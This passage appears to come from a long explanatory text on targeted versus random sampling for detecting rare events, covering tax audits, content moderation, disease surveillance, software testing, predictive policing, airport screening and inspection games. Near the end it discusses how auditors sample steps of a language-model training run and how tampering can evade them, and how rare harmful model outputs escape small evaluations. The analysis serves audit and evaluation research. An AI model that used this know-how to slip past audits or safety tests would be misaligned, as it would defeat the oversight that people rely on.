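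The IRS's research audits now combine both aims, but with far fewer returns selected at random. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, shows that the IRS cut these audits from 14,200 for tax year 2015 to about 4,000. For tax year 2021, the IRS used a model to sort returns into groups and drew 1,500 at random from these groups, giving every return a chance of selection. It picked another 2,500 based on how likely they were to need a large correction.

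On this description, only the 1,500 random audits can be reweighted to represent all taxpayers. Going from 14,200 random audits to 1,500 would triple the standard error if the two designs were equally efficient, though better grouping may offset part of that increase. IRS officials told GAO that they expect more uncertainty and are looking for ways to add data from operational audits. In October 2024, the IRS wrote a plan for evaluating the new design, but GAO still lists that work as incomplete.

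Reweighting also does not correct for tax evasion that auditors miss. The IRS estimates this with a separate statistical model, which raises its estimate of individual underreporting for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the higher estimate is right, audits detect only about half of the underreported tax, and the missed half matters more than any of the biases in the table.

### Violating content on Pinterest

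Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, wants to know what share of each day's views goes to content that breaks a given policy. User reports are a poor guide because many people don't report what they see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has measured this share daily for more than a year. In the paper's examples, a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy.

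A classifier first gives every item a risk score. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its views multiplied by its score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero, and new items without a score get a typical one. Pinterest then applies a ratio form of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator:

estimated share = Σ (violating views / draw probability) / Σ (all views / draw probability)

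The classifier's score affects an item's chance of being drawn but not its label, so a classifier that gets worse makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate degradation and 63% under severe degradation.

In production, using the scores put 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating items in the sample in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential. Another simulation, with 300,000 items, a 0.5% violation rate and a budget of 10,000 labels, shows that the number of violations found is also an unreliable guide to precision.

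Sampling by views multiplied by the classifier score, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to match that precision. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, and wider than with no score. The effective sample size was about 1% of the labels, so 10,000 labels gave the precision of roughly 100. The fourth power is therefore better suited to finding examples of violations than to measuring their rate. The same choice arises wherever it is practical to score every unit with a classifier, including in the review of AI conversations.

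The labelled sample can also help estimate the violating rate in product experiments. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, sort items by classifier score and use the daily labels to estimate the violating share at each score level. They can then estimate the rate in any experiment from its viewing records, without new labels. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time.

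This shortcut assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to be violations in every experiment, so it loses the protection against a bad score. In one test of a filter that removed high-scoring items, direct labelling showed a 19% fall in the targeted content, while the shortcut showed a 27% fall. For a second filter, the figures were 24% and 36%. Both methods detected the effect, but a measure based on the same score as the filter may exaggerate the filter's effect.

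Labelling errors affect both methods. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the language model recognizes 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. The measured rate is then

90% × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% = 0.19%

which is almost double the true rate. With a test sensitivity of r and a false-positive rate of f, the corrected rate is

(measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This recovers the 0.1%, but only if f is accurate. False positives that occur at a rate of 0.1% are also rare events, so by the 100/p rule, measuring their rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 checks of harmless items.

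## When the assumed risk factors are wrong

Visiting 418 high-risk farms gives a 95% chance of detection if high-risk farms, which make up a tenth of all farms, are five times as likely to be infected as the rest. If the relative risk is lower, so is the chance of detection. In every row of the table, 0.2% of all farms are infected, and only the split of infections between the two groups differs.

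| True relative risk | 418 targeted | 376 targeted, 42 random | 209 targeted, 209 random | 418 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 94% | 85% | 57% |
| 2 | 78% | 77% | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 38% | 47% | 57% |
| 0 (all infections elsewhere) | 0% | 8% | 34% | 57% |

Targeting beats random sampling whenever the true relative risk is above 1, so vets who only want to find an infection need to know which farms are riskier, but not how much riskier. Targeting would be worse than random sampling if the relative risk were below 1, which could happen if, for example, farms that buy many cattle also test them on arrival.

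To claim that infection is rare, the vets need a more accurate relative risk. Suppose all 418 targeted farms test negative. If the relative risk is 5, the vets can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of all farms are infected. If it is 2, the limit is 0.39%, and if it is 0.5, the limit is 1.4%. If high-risk farms are never infected, the survey provides no limit on the rate among the other nine-tenths of farms. The test results are the same in all four cases, so the vets cannot use them to tell which relative risk is correct.

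### What a random share buys and costs

Making half the visits random lowers the detection probability by 10 percentage points if the relative risk is 5, and raises it by 34 points if the vets are wrong and all the infections are elsewhere. If these are the only two possibilities, the even split has the better overall chance of detection when the probability of the second is above 22%.

A smaller random share is worthwhile at a lower probability that the risk model is wrong, but replacing even one targeted visit with a random one helps only if that probability is above about 11%. The threshold is this high because a random visit has only a 0.2% chance of finding an infection. With twice the budget in a large country, the threshold falls to 0.6%, because if the risk model is right, 836 targeted visits would almost certainly find an infection and the last few add very little.

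The vets could also keep the even split and pay for more visits. With 654 visits instead of 418, they would have a 95% chance of detection if the relative risk is 5 and a 48% chance if all the infections are elsewhere. A 95% chance in both cases would take well over 1,000 visits, because nearly all of the chance of detection in the second case would have to come from the random visits.

A random share can also show whether the risk model is right, but only slowly when events are rare. In most surveys, it limits the damage from a wrong model long before it shows that the model is wrong. At a rate of 0.2%, 209 random visits find 0.4 infected farms on average. Finding 20, enough for a rough comparison between the groups, would take about 10,000 visits.

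### The debate about partition testing

Software testers argued for years about whether it helps to divide a program's inputs into groups. In partition testing, the tester runs a set number of tests in each group, often because the tester expects inputs in the same group to behave alike. In random testing, the tester picks test inputs at random from all possible inputs. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method of designing tests, and the other recommended it for the final testing of a program.

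In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation. They divided each program's inputs into 25 or 50 groups, and partition testing ran one test per group. Each group had a 2% chance of being one where almost every input caused a failure. Otherwise, fewer than 5% of its inputs did. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure, even though these conditions seemed to favour it. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. The random tests could easily take less work, since they require no analysis of the program.

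Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, looked for conditions that would give partition testing a clear advantage. When they repeated one of the simulations with 25 groups, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. Making the groups more uniform, so that almost all the inputs in a group failed or almost all worked, changed little. Partition testing's advantage grew when the groups with high failure rates were also small, because random tests then seldom reached them.

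Another simulation had 24 groups of inputs that random tests were unlikely to reach. When the program seldom failed overall, partition testing was clearly better if each of these groups had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, which gives at least a 21% chance that one or more groups fail completely. Random testing was better if the chance for each group was 0.1%, which gives a 2% chance across all 24. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitions help when testers suspect particular groups and are right that failures are concentrated there. They recommended targeting extra tests at code written by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failures and code changed late in development.

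They also warned against treating a few successful partition tests as evidence of reliability. One successful test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from normal use. However, *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect.

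Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, found mathematically that partition testing can be better than, as good as or worse than random testing, depending on where the failures are and how many tests each group of inputs gets. For example, suppose a program fails on 9% of its inputs. One group contains 90% of the inputs and another contains 10%, and the tester can run 20 tests. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

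| Location of the failures | 10 tests in each group | 20 random tests | 18 in the large group, 2 in the small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, where 10% of inputs fail | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| Small group, where 90% of inputs fail | almost 100% | 85% | 99% |

If the failures are in the large group, giving both groups the same number of tests is much worse than random testing, because half the tests go to a tenth of the inputs, where there are no failures to find. Dividing the tests in proportion to group size avoids this loss and keeps most of the gain when the failures are in the small group. Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing when all groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) generalized some of their results, and Chen and Yu's work from this period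 extended the guarantee to groups of different sizes.

### Why proportional sampling is safe

The proof applies to farms as well as programs. Let group i contain a share wᵢ of all units and have an event rate rᵢ. The overall event rate is then

p = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

A proportional plan makes n × wᵢ of its n draws in group i. With a perfect test, the chance that it misses every event is

(1 − r₁)^(n × w₁) × (1 − r₂)^(n × w₂) × …

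The logarithm of this chance is

n × [w₁ × ln(1 − r₁) + w₂ × ln(1 − r₂) + …]

Since the shares add up to 1, the expression in brackets is a weighted average of logarithms. The logarithm is a concave function, which means its curve bends downward, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The expression in brackets is therefore at most

ln(w₁ × (1 − r₁) + w₂ × (1 − r₂) + …) = ln(1 − p)

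Multiplying by n gives n × ln(1 − p), the logarithm of the chance that n random draws miss every event. Proportional sampling is therefore never more likely than simple random sampling to miss every event, wherever the events are. The two chances are equal only if every group has the same event rate. For an imperfect test, replacing each rᵢ with rᵢ × Se gives the same result.

According to Chen and colleagues, Chen and Yu proved in 2000 that proportional sampling is the only way of dividing the sample that has this guarantee for every program. Any other plan gives at least one group less than its proportional share. If the only events are a few in that group, the plan is less likely than random sampling to find one.

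Exact proportions often require fractions of a test. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with one test in each group, then giving each further test to the group where the smallest share of inputs has been tested. Rounding removes the strict guarantee, but the loss is usually small. In simulations, about 99% of nearly proportional plans had a better average chance of finding a failure than random testing.

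Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes partition testing imitate random testing, and that the difference is usually small. Chen and colleagues replied that he had mostly compared them in cases where both were almost certain to find a failure, which left little room for improvement. They also cited an experiment on programs with planted errors, in which the tester divided the inputs into equal groups and ran one test in each. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at most.

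Ntafos was right that proportional sampling improves detection little over random sampling when rare events are spread thinly over large groups. If vets divide 418 visits in proportion to group size and the relative risk is 5, their chance of detection is only 0.03 percentage points higher than with random sampling. The gain is large only when some group has a high event rate. For example, if 1% of inputs form a group that always fails, 100 proportional tests will include one from that group and find a failure, while 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the group.

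Proportional sampling also cannot replace good information about risk, because it gives high-risk farms no extra visits. It is more useful for choosing the random visits in a mostly targeted survey. Dividing those visits among regions or types of farm in proportion to their size covers each one and, apart from rounding, never lowers the chance of detection.

### Records that confirm the risk model

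A wrong risk model can also produce data that seem to support it. If vets visit only farms that buy cattle, every infection they find will be on a farm that buys cattle, whatever the true relative risk. An analyst who uses these records to update the model may conclude that buying cattle is even more dangerous than the vets had assumed. Comparing infections per visit instead of total infections would help only if the vets had also visited farms that don't buy cattle.

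Researchers have studied this problem most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated how many people used illegal drugs in each part of Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

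Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. Following its predictions would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. To study feedback, they added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm would have sent police and used the new records for later predictions. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest of the city then kept growing.

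The 20% increase was an assumption, and a national survey may not accurately describe drug use in Oakland. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study used PredPol's published algorithm, not predictions the company had made for a police force. The study therefore shows how feedback can arise, but it does not measure how much occurred in any city.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crimes in area A, and black balls those in area B. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to patrol that area the next day.

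If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols eventually settles, but not necessarily at half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Early luck can therefore create a lasting difference between the records of two identical areas.

If a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100%, but this can be extremely slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore chance, it would need about 350 billion balls before A's share fell to 10%. When crime rates are this similar, early luck matters much more in practice than the eventual outcome.

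Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, which requires an accurate estimate of both rates. Sending every patrol to B would discover the most crimes in this model. But when almost all patrols go to B, A appears from the records to have almost no crime, and police are unlikely to notice if crime there increases.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crimes, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. They gradually removed old records because PredPol uses only recent data. The busier area should have received 57% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% within 1,000 days.

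Including crimes reported by residents reduces the problem because these reports do not depend on where police patrol. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the model's formula gives the busier area 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents in both areas report crime equally reliably and that patrols do not affect reporting, which may be too optimistic.

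### Correcting the records

The proposed correction is to discard more of the crimes discovered in places that police visit often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the analyst randomly discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. For crime rates a and b, the chances that a day's patrol adds a crime to the records are then

area A: 90% × a × 10% = 9% × a

area B: 10% × b × 90% = 9% × b

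The remaining records therefore reflect the ratio between the two crime rates instead of the number of patrols. However, the analyst discards 82% of all discoveries if the rates are equal. Reweighting the discoveries with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, as in the tax audits, corrects the records without discarding any.

Ensign and colleagues tested the first version of the correction on PredPol's algorithm without changing the algorithm. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions varied widely and did not settle at the right ratio. The corrected predictions were still noisy but varied around the right ratio.

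Both versions require every area to have a known chance of being patrolled. In the simulation, officers chose an area at random, with probabilities based on the predicted crime rates. In normal use, PredPol sent officers to the areas with the highest predictions, so the correction would require assigning some patrols at random to the other areas.

The correction also assumes that patrols are equally good at discovering crime in both areas. If officers search more aggressively in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) adds that corrections like this suit systems trained on arrest data. Systems that use other records may need a different correction.

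Feedback is also less regular with real crime data than in the urn. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, but not steadily. Bias could fall when reported crime moved to other neighbourhoods, then rise again, so a temporary fall does not show that the feedback has stopped.

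### Auditing a training run

A customer who pays a company to fine-tune a language model (train it further) on the customer's data may want to check that the company did the work as agreed. An auditor can repeat individual training steps and compare the results with the company's records, but repeating every step would take as much computation as the training itself. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests whether auditors can use unusual values in the records to choose which steps to check.

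Their method gives each step an anomaly score based on how much it changed the model and how much the model's error changed from the step before. About 80% of the checks go to the 15% of steps with the highest scores. The other 20% are drawn at random from all the steps not already chosen, including any remaining high-scoring ones. Rounding favours the high-scoring steps, so an audit with only four checks includes no random checks.

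The researchers tampered with five steps in each of six training runs of 200 steps. In three runs, they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. In each of these three runs, three of the five altered steps were among the high-scoring ones. An auditor needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 when choosing steps uniformly at random.

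Each of the other three runs skipped the model update at five steps. In two of them, none of the skipped steps had a high score, and targeting needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random sampling. The auditor first checked the 30 high-scoring steps, which were all sound, and then needed another 62 checks among the remaining 170 steps. In the third run, one skipped step had a high score, which was enough to reduce the number of checks to 33.

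Xia and colleagues also simulated tampering that left unusual values in the records and tampering that didn't. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step.

| Altered steps out of 200 | Uniform sampling | Targeted, clear traces | Targeted, no traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 33 | 183 |
| 5 | 74 | 13 | 92 |
| 20 | 21 | 3 | 48 |

When tampering leaves no traces, targeting always needs more checks than uniform sampling. With one altered step, the increase is less than 2%, because the auditor has to check almost every step with either method. With 20 altered steps, targeting needs more than twice as many checks, because uniform sampling would find an altered step quickly, while most of the targeted audit's checks go first to harmless high-scoring steps.

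The researchers then timed full audits of a smaller model trained for 100 steps. They set the number of checks according to how well the scores had identified each kind of tampering. For five steps with a changed learning rate, targeting reduced the checks from 37 to 12 and the median time by 49%. Time fell less than the number of checks because an auditor often has to repeat several earlier steps to check one. For ten steps with a changed learning rate, the time fell by 67%. For five skipped updates that did not receive high scores, targeting increased the checks from 37 to 46 and the time by 38%.

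These savings depend on information that a real auditor would not have. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing how many steps they had altered and how many of those had high scores. An auditor who expected a changed learning rate and so made only 12 checks would have only a small chance of selecting a skipped update. The company being audited also supplies the values used to calculate the scores, so it could make altered steps look normal.

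## Offenders who adapt to the search

Smugglers and tax evaders can learn what attracts a search and avoid it, whereas an infection doesn't become harder to find because vets start visiting farms that buy cattle. None of the sampling plans so far allows for offenders who adapt. In Press's, for example, the offender does not react to the airport's choice of whom to check. When offenders react, a risk factor that was accurate at first can become inaccurate because searchers use it.

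### Probing a passenger score

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced CAPS, a program that scored airline passengers by comparing their ticket purchases with a secret profile. It picked the highest scorers on each flight, plus a few passengers at random, for extra checks. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that a terrorist group could defeat CAPS without knowing the profile. The group first sends members on flights without weapons. Passengers notice when an officer unpacks their bags, so the group learns from each trip how CAPS rates that member. When a member has passed several times with no extra checks, the group sends that member with the weapon.

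In the paper's model, the airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time, and that the ordinary check catches one 25% of the time. If the airport picks the 8% at random, its chance of catching an attacker is

8% × 75% + 92% × 25% = 29%

Now suppose it picks 6% by score and 2% at random. If the score selects the attacker with probability C, the chance becomes

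2% × 75% + C × 75% + (98% − C) × 25% = 26% + C/2

A score that selects half of all attackers raises the chance of catching an attacker to 51%, and any score that selects more than 6% of them beats random selection. But probing pushes that share toward zero, which lowers the chance to 26%, compared with 29% under random selection.

Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of score distribution and number of practice trips. When the group required four trips without selection before an attack, CAPS did worse than random selection. At six trips, the score no longer helped. More accurate profiles hardly changed these results. In one of them, terrorists scored 70 on average and other passengers 20, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. About one terrorist in six would still score too low for selection on a typical flight, and the group needs only one such member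 to carry out an attack.

The method works only if a member's score stays about the same between the practice trips and the attack. The group also needs enough members to find one with a low score, and police must have no reason to arrest them on the practice trips. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite press reports that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had practised on the flights they later seized. These reports show that terrorists make practice trips, but not that the trips defeated the score. CAPS selected six of the 19 hijackers that day, and those six still boarded.

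### When probing discourages an attack

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, object that a terrorist group does not have unlimited members with independent scores. If each member has an independent 90% chance of being selected, a group of 20 has an 88% chance of including someone who isn't selected, but a group of five has only a 41% chance. If intelligence services know that the members are connected, the chances are even lower. The assumption of unlimited members is more realistic for an online service, including an AI service, where one person can open many accounts.

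Martonosi and Barnett also point out that probing can give an attacker bad news. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of selection for a thorough search, which would catch him 85% of the time. The ordinary check would catch him 20% of the time. Without a practice trip, his chance of success is

60% × 15% + 40% × 80% = 41%

The attacker will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. If he makes a practice trip and the airport selects him, he learns that his chance is only 15%, and he gives up. He therefore attacks only in the 40% of cases where the airport does not select him, and succeeds in 80% of those, or 32% of all cases.

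The result depends on the lowest chance of success that he will accept.

| Lowest chance he will accept | Successful attack without probing | Successful attack with probing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| Between 15% and 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Between 41% and 80% | 0% | 32% |

The cautious attacker in the last row would stay at home if he could not probe. The lone attacker also has nobody to replace him. If he had one accomplice with an independent score, the chance of a successful attack after probing would rise from 32% to 51%, above the chance without probing.

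Both papers favour improving the ordinary check, because every passenger goes through it and a low score does not help anyone avoid it. Martonosi and Barnett guess that the ordinary check catches 20% of attackers, a thorough search catches 50%, and the score selects half of all attackers for the thorough search. Screening then stops 35% of attempts. Raising both detection rates by five percentage points increases this to 40%. A better score would have to select 67% of attackers to achieve the same result.

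### Random schedules that favour the likelier target

An inspection game is a model in which an inspector decides where to look and an offender decides where, or whether, to offend. Suppose there are two channels, such as two entrances to a port, and the inspector can watch only one at a time. The offender gains 3 from an uncaught offence through channel A and 1 from an uncaught offence through channel B, and the inspector loses the same amount. The inspector always catches an offence in the channel being watched. The offender knows how often the inspector watches each channel, but not which one the inspector will watch today.

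If the inspector watches A for a share q of the time, the offender's average gain is

through A: 3 × (1 − q)

through B: 1 × q

The offender chooses whichever is larger, and that is the loss the inspector concedes.

| Time spent watching A | Gain through A | Gain through B | Loss conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Watching A more often makes B more attractive, so the conceded loss is smallest when the two gains are equal. This happens when 3 × (1 − q) = q, or q = 3/4. The best plan is therefore both targeted and random, watching A three times as often as B but never letting the offender be sure that B is unguarded. The inspector should ignore any third channel worth 0.5, because the offender can already gain 0.75 from A or B.

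The balance also depends on test sensitivity. If the inspector catches only 80% of offences on the watched channel, the best plan is to watch A 87.5% of the time, which limits the offender's expected gain to 0.9. If sensitivity is below two-thirds, the inspector should always watch A, because A is worth more to the offender even when watched than B is when unwatched.

Since the offender in this example already knows q, the inspector loses nothing by publishing it. Only the daily draw has to stay secret. CAPS, by contrast, relied on a profile that its designers had to keep secret, and offenders could learn part of it by taking practice trips.

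Publishing the schedule does not protect an inspector who misjudges what offenders want. If B is really worth 3 to offenders and A is worth 1, an inspector who watches A three-quarters of the time lets them gain an average of 2.25 by targeting B, while an even split would limit that gain to 1.5.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Six roads lead into Los Angeles International Airport, and the police did not have enough officers for checkpoints on all of them at all times, according to a researcher interviewed in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. In August 2007 the airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomizes the checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals.

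ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other observes it before acting. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that the program allows for uncertainty about what type of attacker the airport faces. Officers can occasionally adjust or override its schedule to fit local constraints, but frequent overrides could bring back the patterns the program is meant to remove.

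The airport first used ARMOR as an experiment and adopted it for regular operations within a year, according to Teamcore (2008), the research group that developed it. The adoption suggests that the police found the schedules practical, but it provides almost no evidence that ARMOR prevents attacks. If an airport without the program suffered one attack every 20 years on average, it would still have a 95% chance of no attack in any single year. The developers can calculate how well a schedule performs within the game, but the result depends on their assumptions about what attackers want.

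Counting the weapons or drugs found at checkpoints would not answer the question either, because a better schedule may raise the count by catching more offenders or lower it by keeping them away.

### Search rates and deterrence

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, model how police searches deter drivers from carrying drugs. A driver who carries drugs gains u if the police do not search the car and loses j if they do. If the police search such drivers with probability γ, the average gain from carrying drugs is

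(1 − γ) × u − γ × j

The expected payoff from carrying drugs is zero when the search rate γ equals u/(u + j), and negative when γ is higher. An officer gains 1 from finding drugs and loses t on each search, so searching is worthwhile only if the chance of finding drugs is at least t.

Suppose u = 1, j = 9 and t = 0.3. A search rate above 10% would deter every driver from carrying drugs, but police would then find nothing and stop searching. If they never searched, every driver would carry drugs and searching would be worthwhile again. The model is in equilibrium when police search 10% of drivers and 30% of drivers carry drugs.

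If a second group gains three times as much from carrying drugs, its equilibrium search rate is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. The share of its drivers who carry drugs is still 30%, because searching either group takes officers the same effort. Police therefore search the two groups at different rates but find drugs in the same share of searches.

In this model, offenders adapt to the search, so random searches of each group have equal success rates once police have made full use of group membership as a useful risk factor. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from equal rates that group membership did not predict offending, as they could if offenders never adapted.

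Knowles and colleagues used this prediction to test for racial prejudice in about 1,600 searches on a Maryland highway between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches, although a study from the period estimated that they made up 18% of motorists. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. In the model, the similar rates for Black and white drivers are consistent with officers who only want to find drugs. The lower rate for Hispanic drivers suggests prejudice against them, but it comes from only 97 searches.

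Success rates should be equal across groups if drivers know roughly how often police search people like them and adjust their behaviour, and if officers care only about the number of finds and the resources used in searching. Police must also be able to search enough drivers to change how drivers behave. If drivers don't respond, officers should keep searching the group with the highest success rate, and the rates stay unequal. Antonovics and Knight (2005) show in *A New Look at Racial Profiling* that the test based on success rates is not robust to other modelling assumptions. Persico and Todd extend the model in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* to include drivers who change some of their characteristics to avoid searches.

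Officers also need enough successful searches to compare the groups. They can get enough when a third of searches succeed, but not when the event is a terrorist attack that occurs once in many millions of trips.

The model also shows how rewarding officers for finds can undermine deterrence. If police committed to searching 11% of the first group, none of its drivers would carry drugs, and the searches would find nothing. Officers who wanted finds would then search less, and drivers would start carrying drugs again. To keep deterring them, police would have to continue the searches even though they would look useless in the records.

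### When targeting increases offending

On a fixed budget, searching one group more means searching another less. In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, Harcourt (2006) accepts that targeting a higher-offending group finds more offenders at first. But he objects that total offending can rise if the targeted group responds less to policing than everyone else does.

Suppose a road has 2,000 van drivers, of whom 8% carry drugs, and 8,000 car drivers, of whom 4% do. Police search 1,000 drivers at random, or 10% of each group. They then move searches from cars to vans until the success rates are equal. With a weak response, each extra percentage point of van drivers searched lowers offending among them by 0.1 points, while each point fewer of car drivers searched raises offending among them by 0.4 points. With a strong response, the figures are 0.4 points for van drivers and 0.1 points for car drivers.

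| | Random searches | Targeted, van drivers respond weakly | Targeted, van drivers respond strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van drivers searched | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Car drivers searched | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Van drivers carrying drugs | 8% | 6% | 4.2% |
| Car drivers carrying drugs | 4% | 6% | 4.2% |
| All drivers carrying drugs | 480 | 600 | 424 |
| Drivers caught | 48 | 60 | 42 |

If van drivers respond weakly, police catch 25% more offenders, but 25% more drivers carry drugs. If they respond strongly, both numbers fall. Police who judged the two outcomes by the number of drivers caught would prefer the one with more crime. This effect only requires car drivers to respond to the lower risk of a search. As Shalizi notes in a review of Harcourt's work, it does not require the planning or coordination of Carnival Booth.

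Moving a search from cars to vans reduces offending if it deters more offences among van drivers than it permits among car drivers. Harcourt's condition is correct if "responds less" means that each search deters fewer offences. But economists usually measure responsiveness as a percentage change, called elasticity, and by that measure a lower response among van drivers is not enough to increase offending. Van drivers start out offending twice as often, so the same percentage response prevents twice as many offences per search. The first few searches moved to vans would increase offending only if van drivers were less than half as responsive as car drivers in percentage terms.

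Offending is also not necessarily lowest when success rates are equal. In a later version of their paper, Knowles and colleagues say that requiring police to ignore race may sometimes make drug enforcement more efficient. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a reply to Harcourt, argues that profiling is always efficient. That is true for a planner who knows how each group responds and can choose to search either one more, since the planner can still split searches evenly, but it is not true for police who simply follow success rates.

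Evidence on how groups respond is scarce. Harcourt describes studies of the metal detectors that US airports installed in 1973. One study estimated that mandatory screening prevented between 41 and 67 hijackings. Later studies found an increase in other attacks, including hostage-takings and assassinations. But every passenger had to pass through the detectors, so these studies show that terrorists changed their methods, not that they shifted from a targeted group to an untargeted one. Harcourt's example of such a shift comes from Israel, where most early suicide bombers were religious young men. Women and secular Palestinians began to volunteer in 2002. Profiling may have contributed, but so may many other changes in the conflict.

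Harcourt concludes that nobody knows whether racial profiling reduces terrorism or increases it, and that governments therefore have no good reason to accept the harm it does to civil rights. Moskos, reviewing Harcourt's book *Against Prediction*, finds its argument that profiling increases crime more intriguing in theory than in practice. The book also argues that only random searches allow a fair comparison of offending between groups. Even random searches would measure offending at only one search rate. To learn how each group responds to being searched more or less often, police would have to vary the group's search rate at random between places or periods and measure offending with a separate random sample.

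## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model can answer the same question safely a thousand times and harmfully the next time, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that it recalculates at every step. A harmful answer can therefore be rare because the query is unusual, such as an oddly worded request that gets past the model's safety training, or because the model rarely gives a harmful answer to an ordinary query.

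Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If query x makes up a share D(x) of all queries and has elicitation probability e(x), the overall rate of harmful answers is

p = Σ D(x) × e(x)

Very different models can have the same p. Suppose two models each give one harmful answer per million. Model A answers one query in a million harmfully every time and never answers the others harmfully. Model B has an elicitation probability of one in a million for every query. The table gives a tester's chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

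| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries, one answer each | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 queries, 1,000 answers each | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 queries, one answer each | 63% | 63% |

Repeated answers to one query may add little information beyond the first. A tester who only wants to find a harmful answer should therefore prefer new queries, unless they are scarce or expensive. Repeating a query is useful for measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer.

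A small test will probably miss the problem in either model. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Either model above would have a 99.9% chance of passing a 1,000-query test, but would give about 1,000 harmful answers for every billion queries.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

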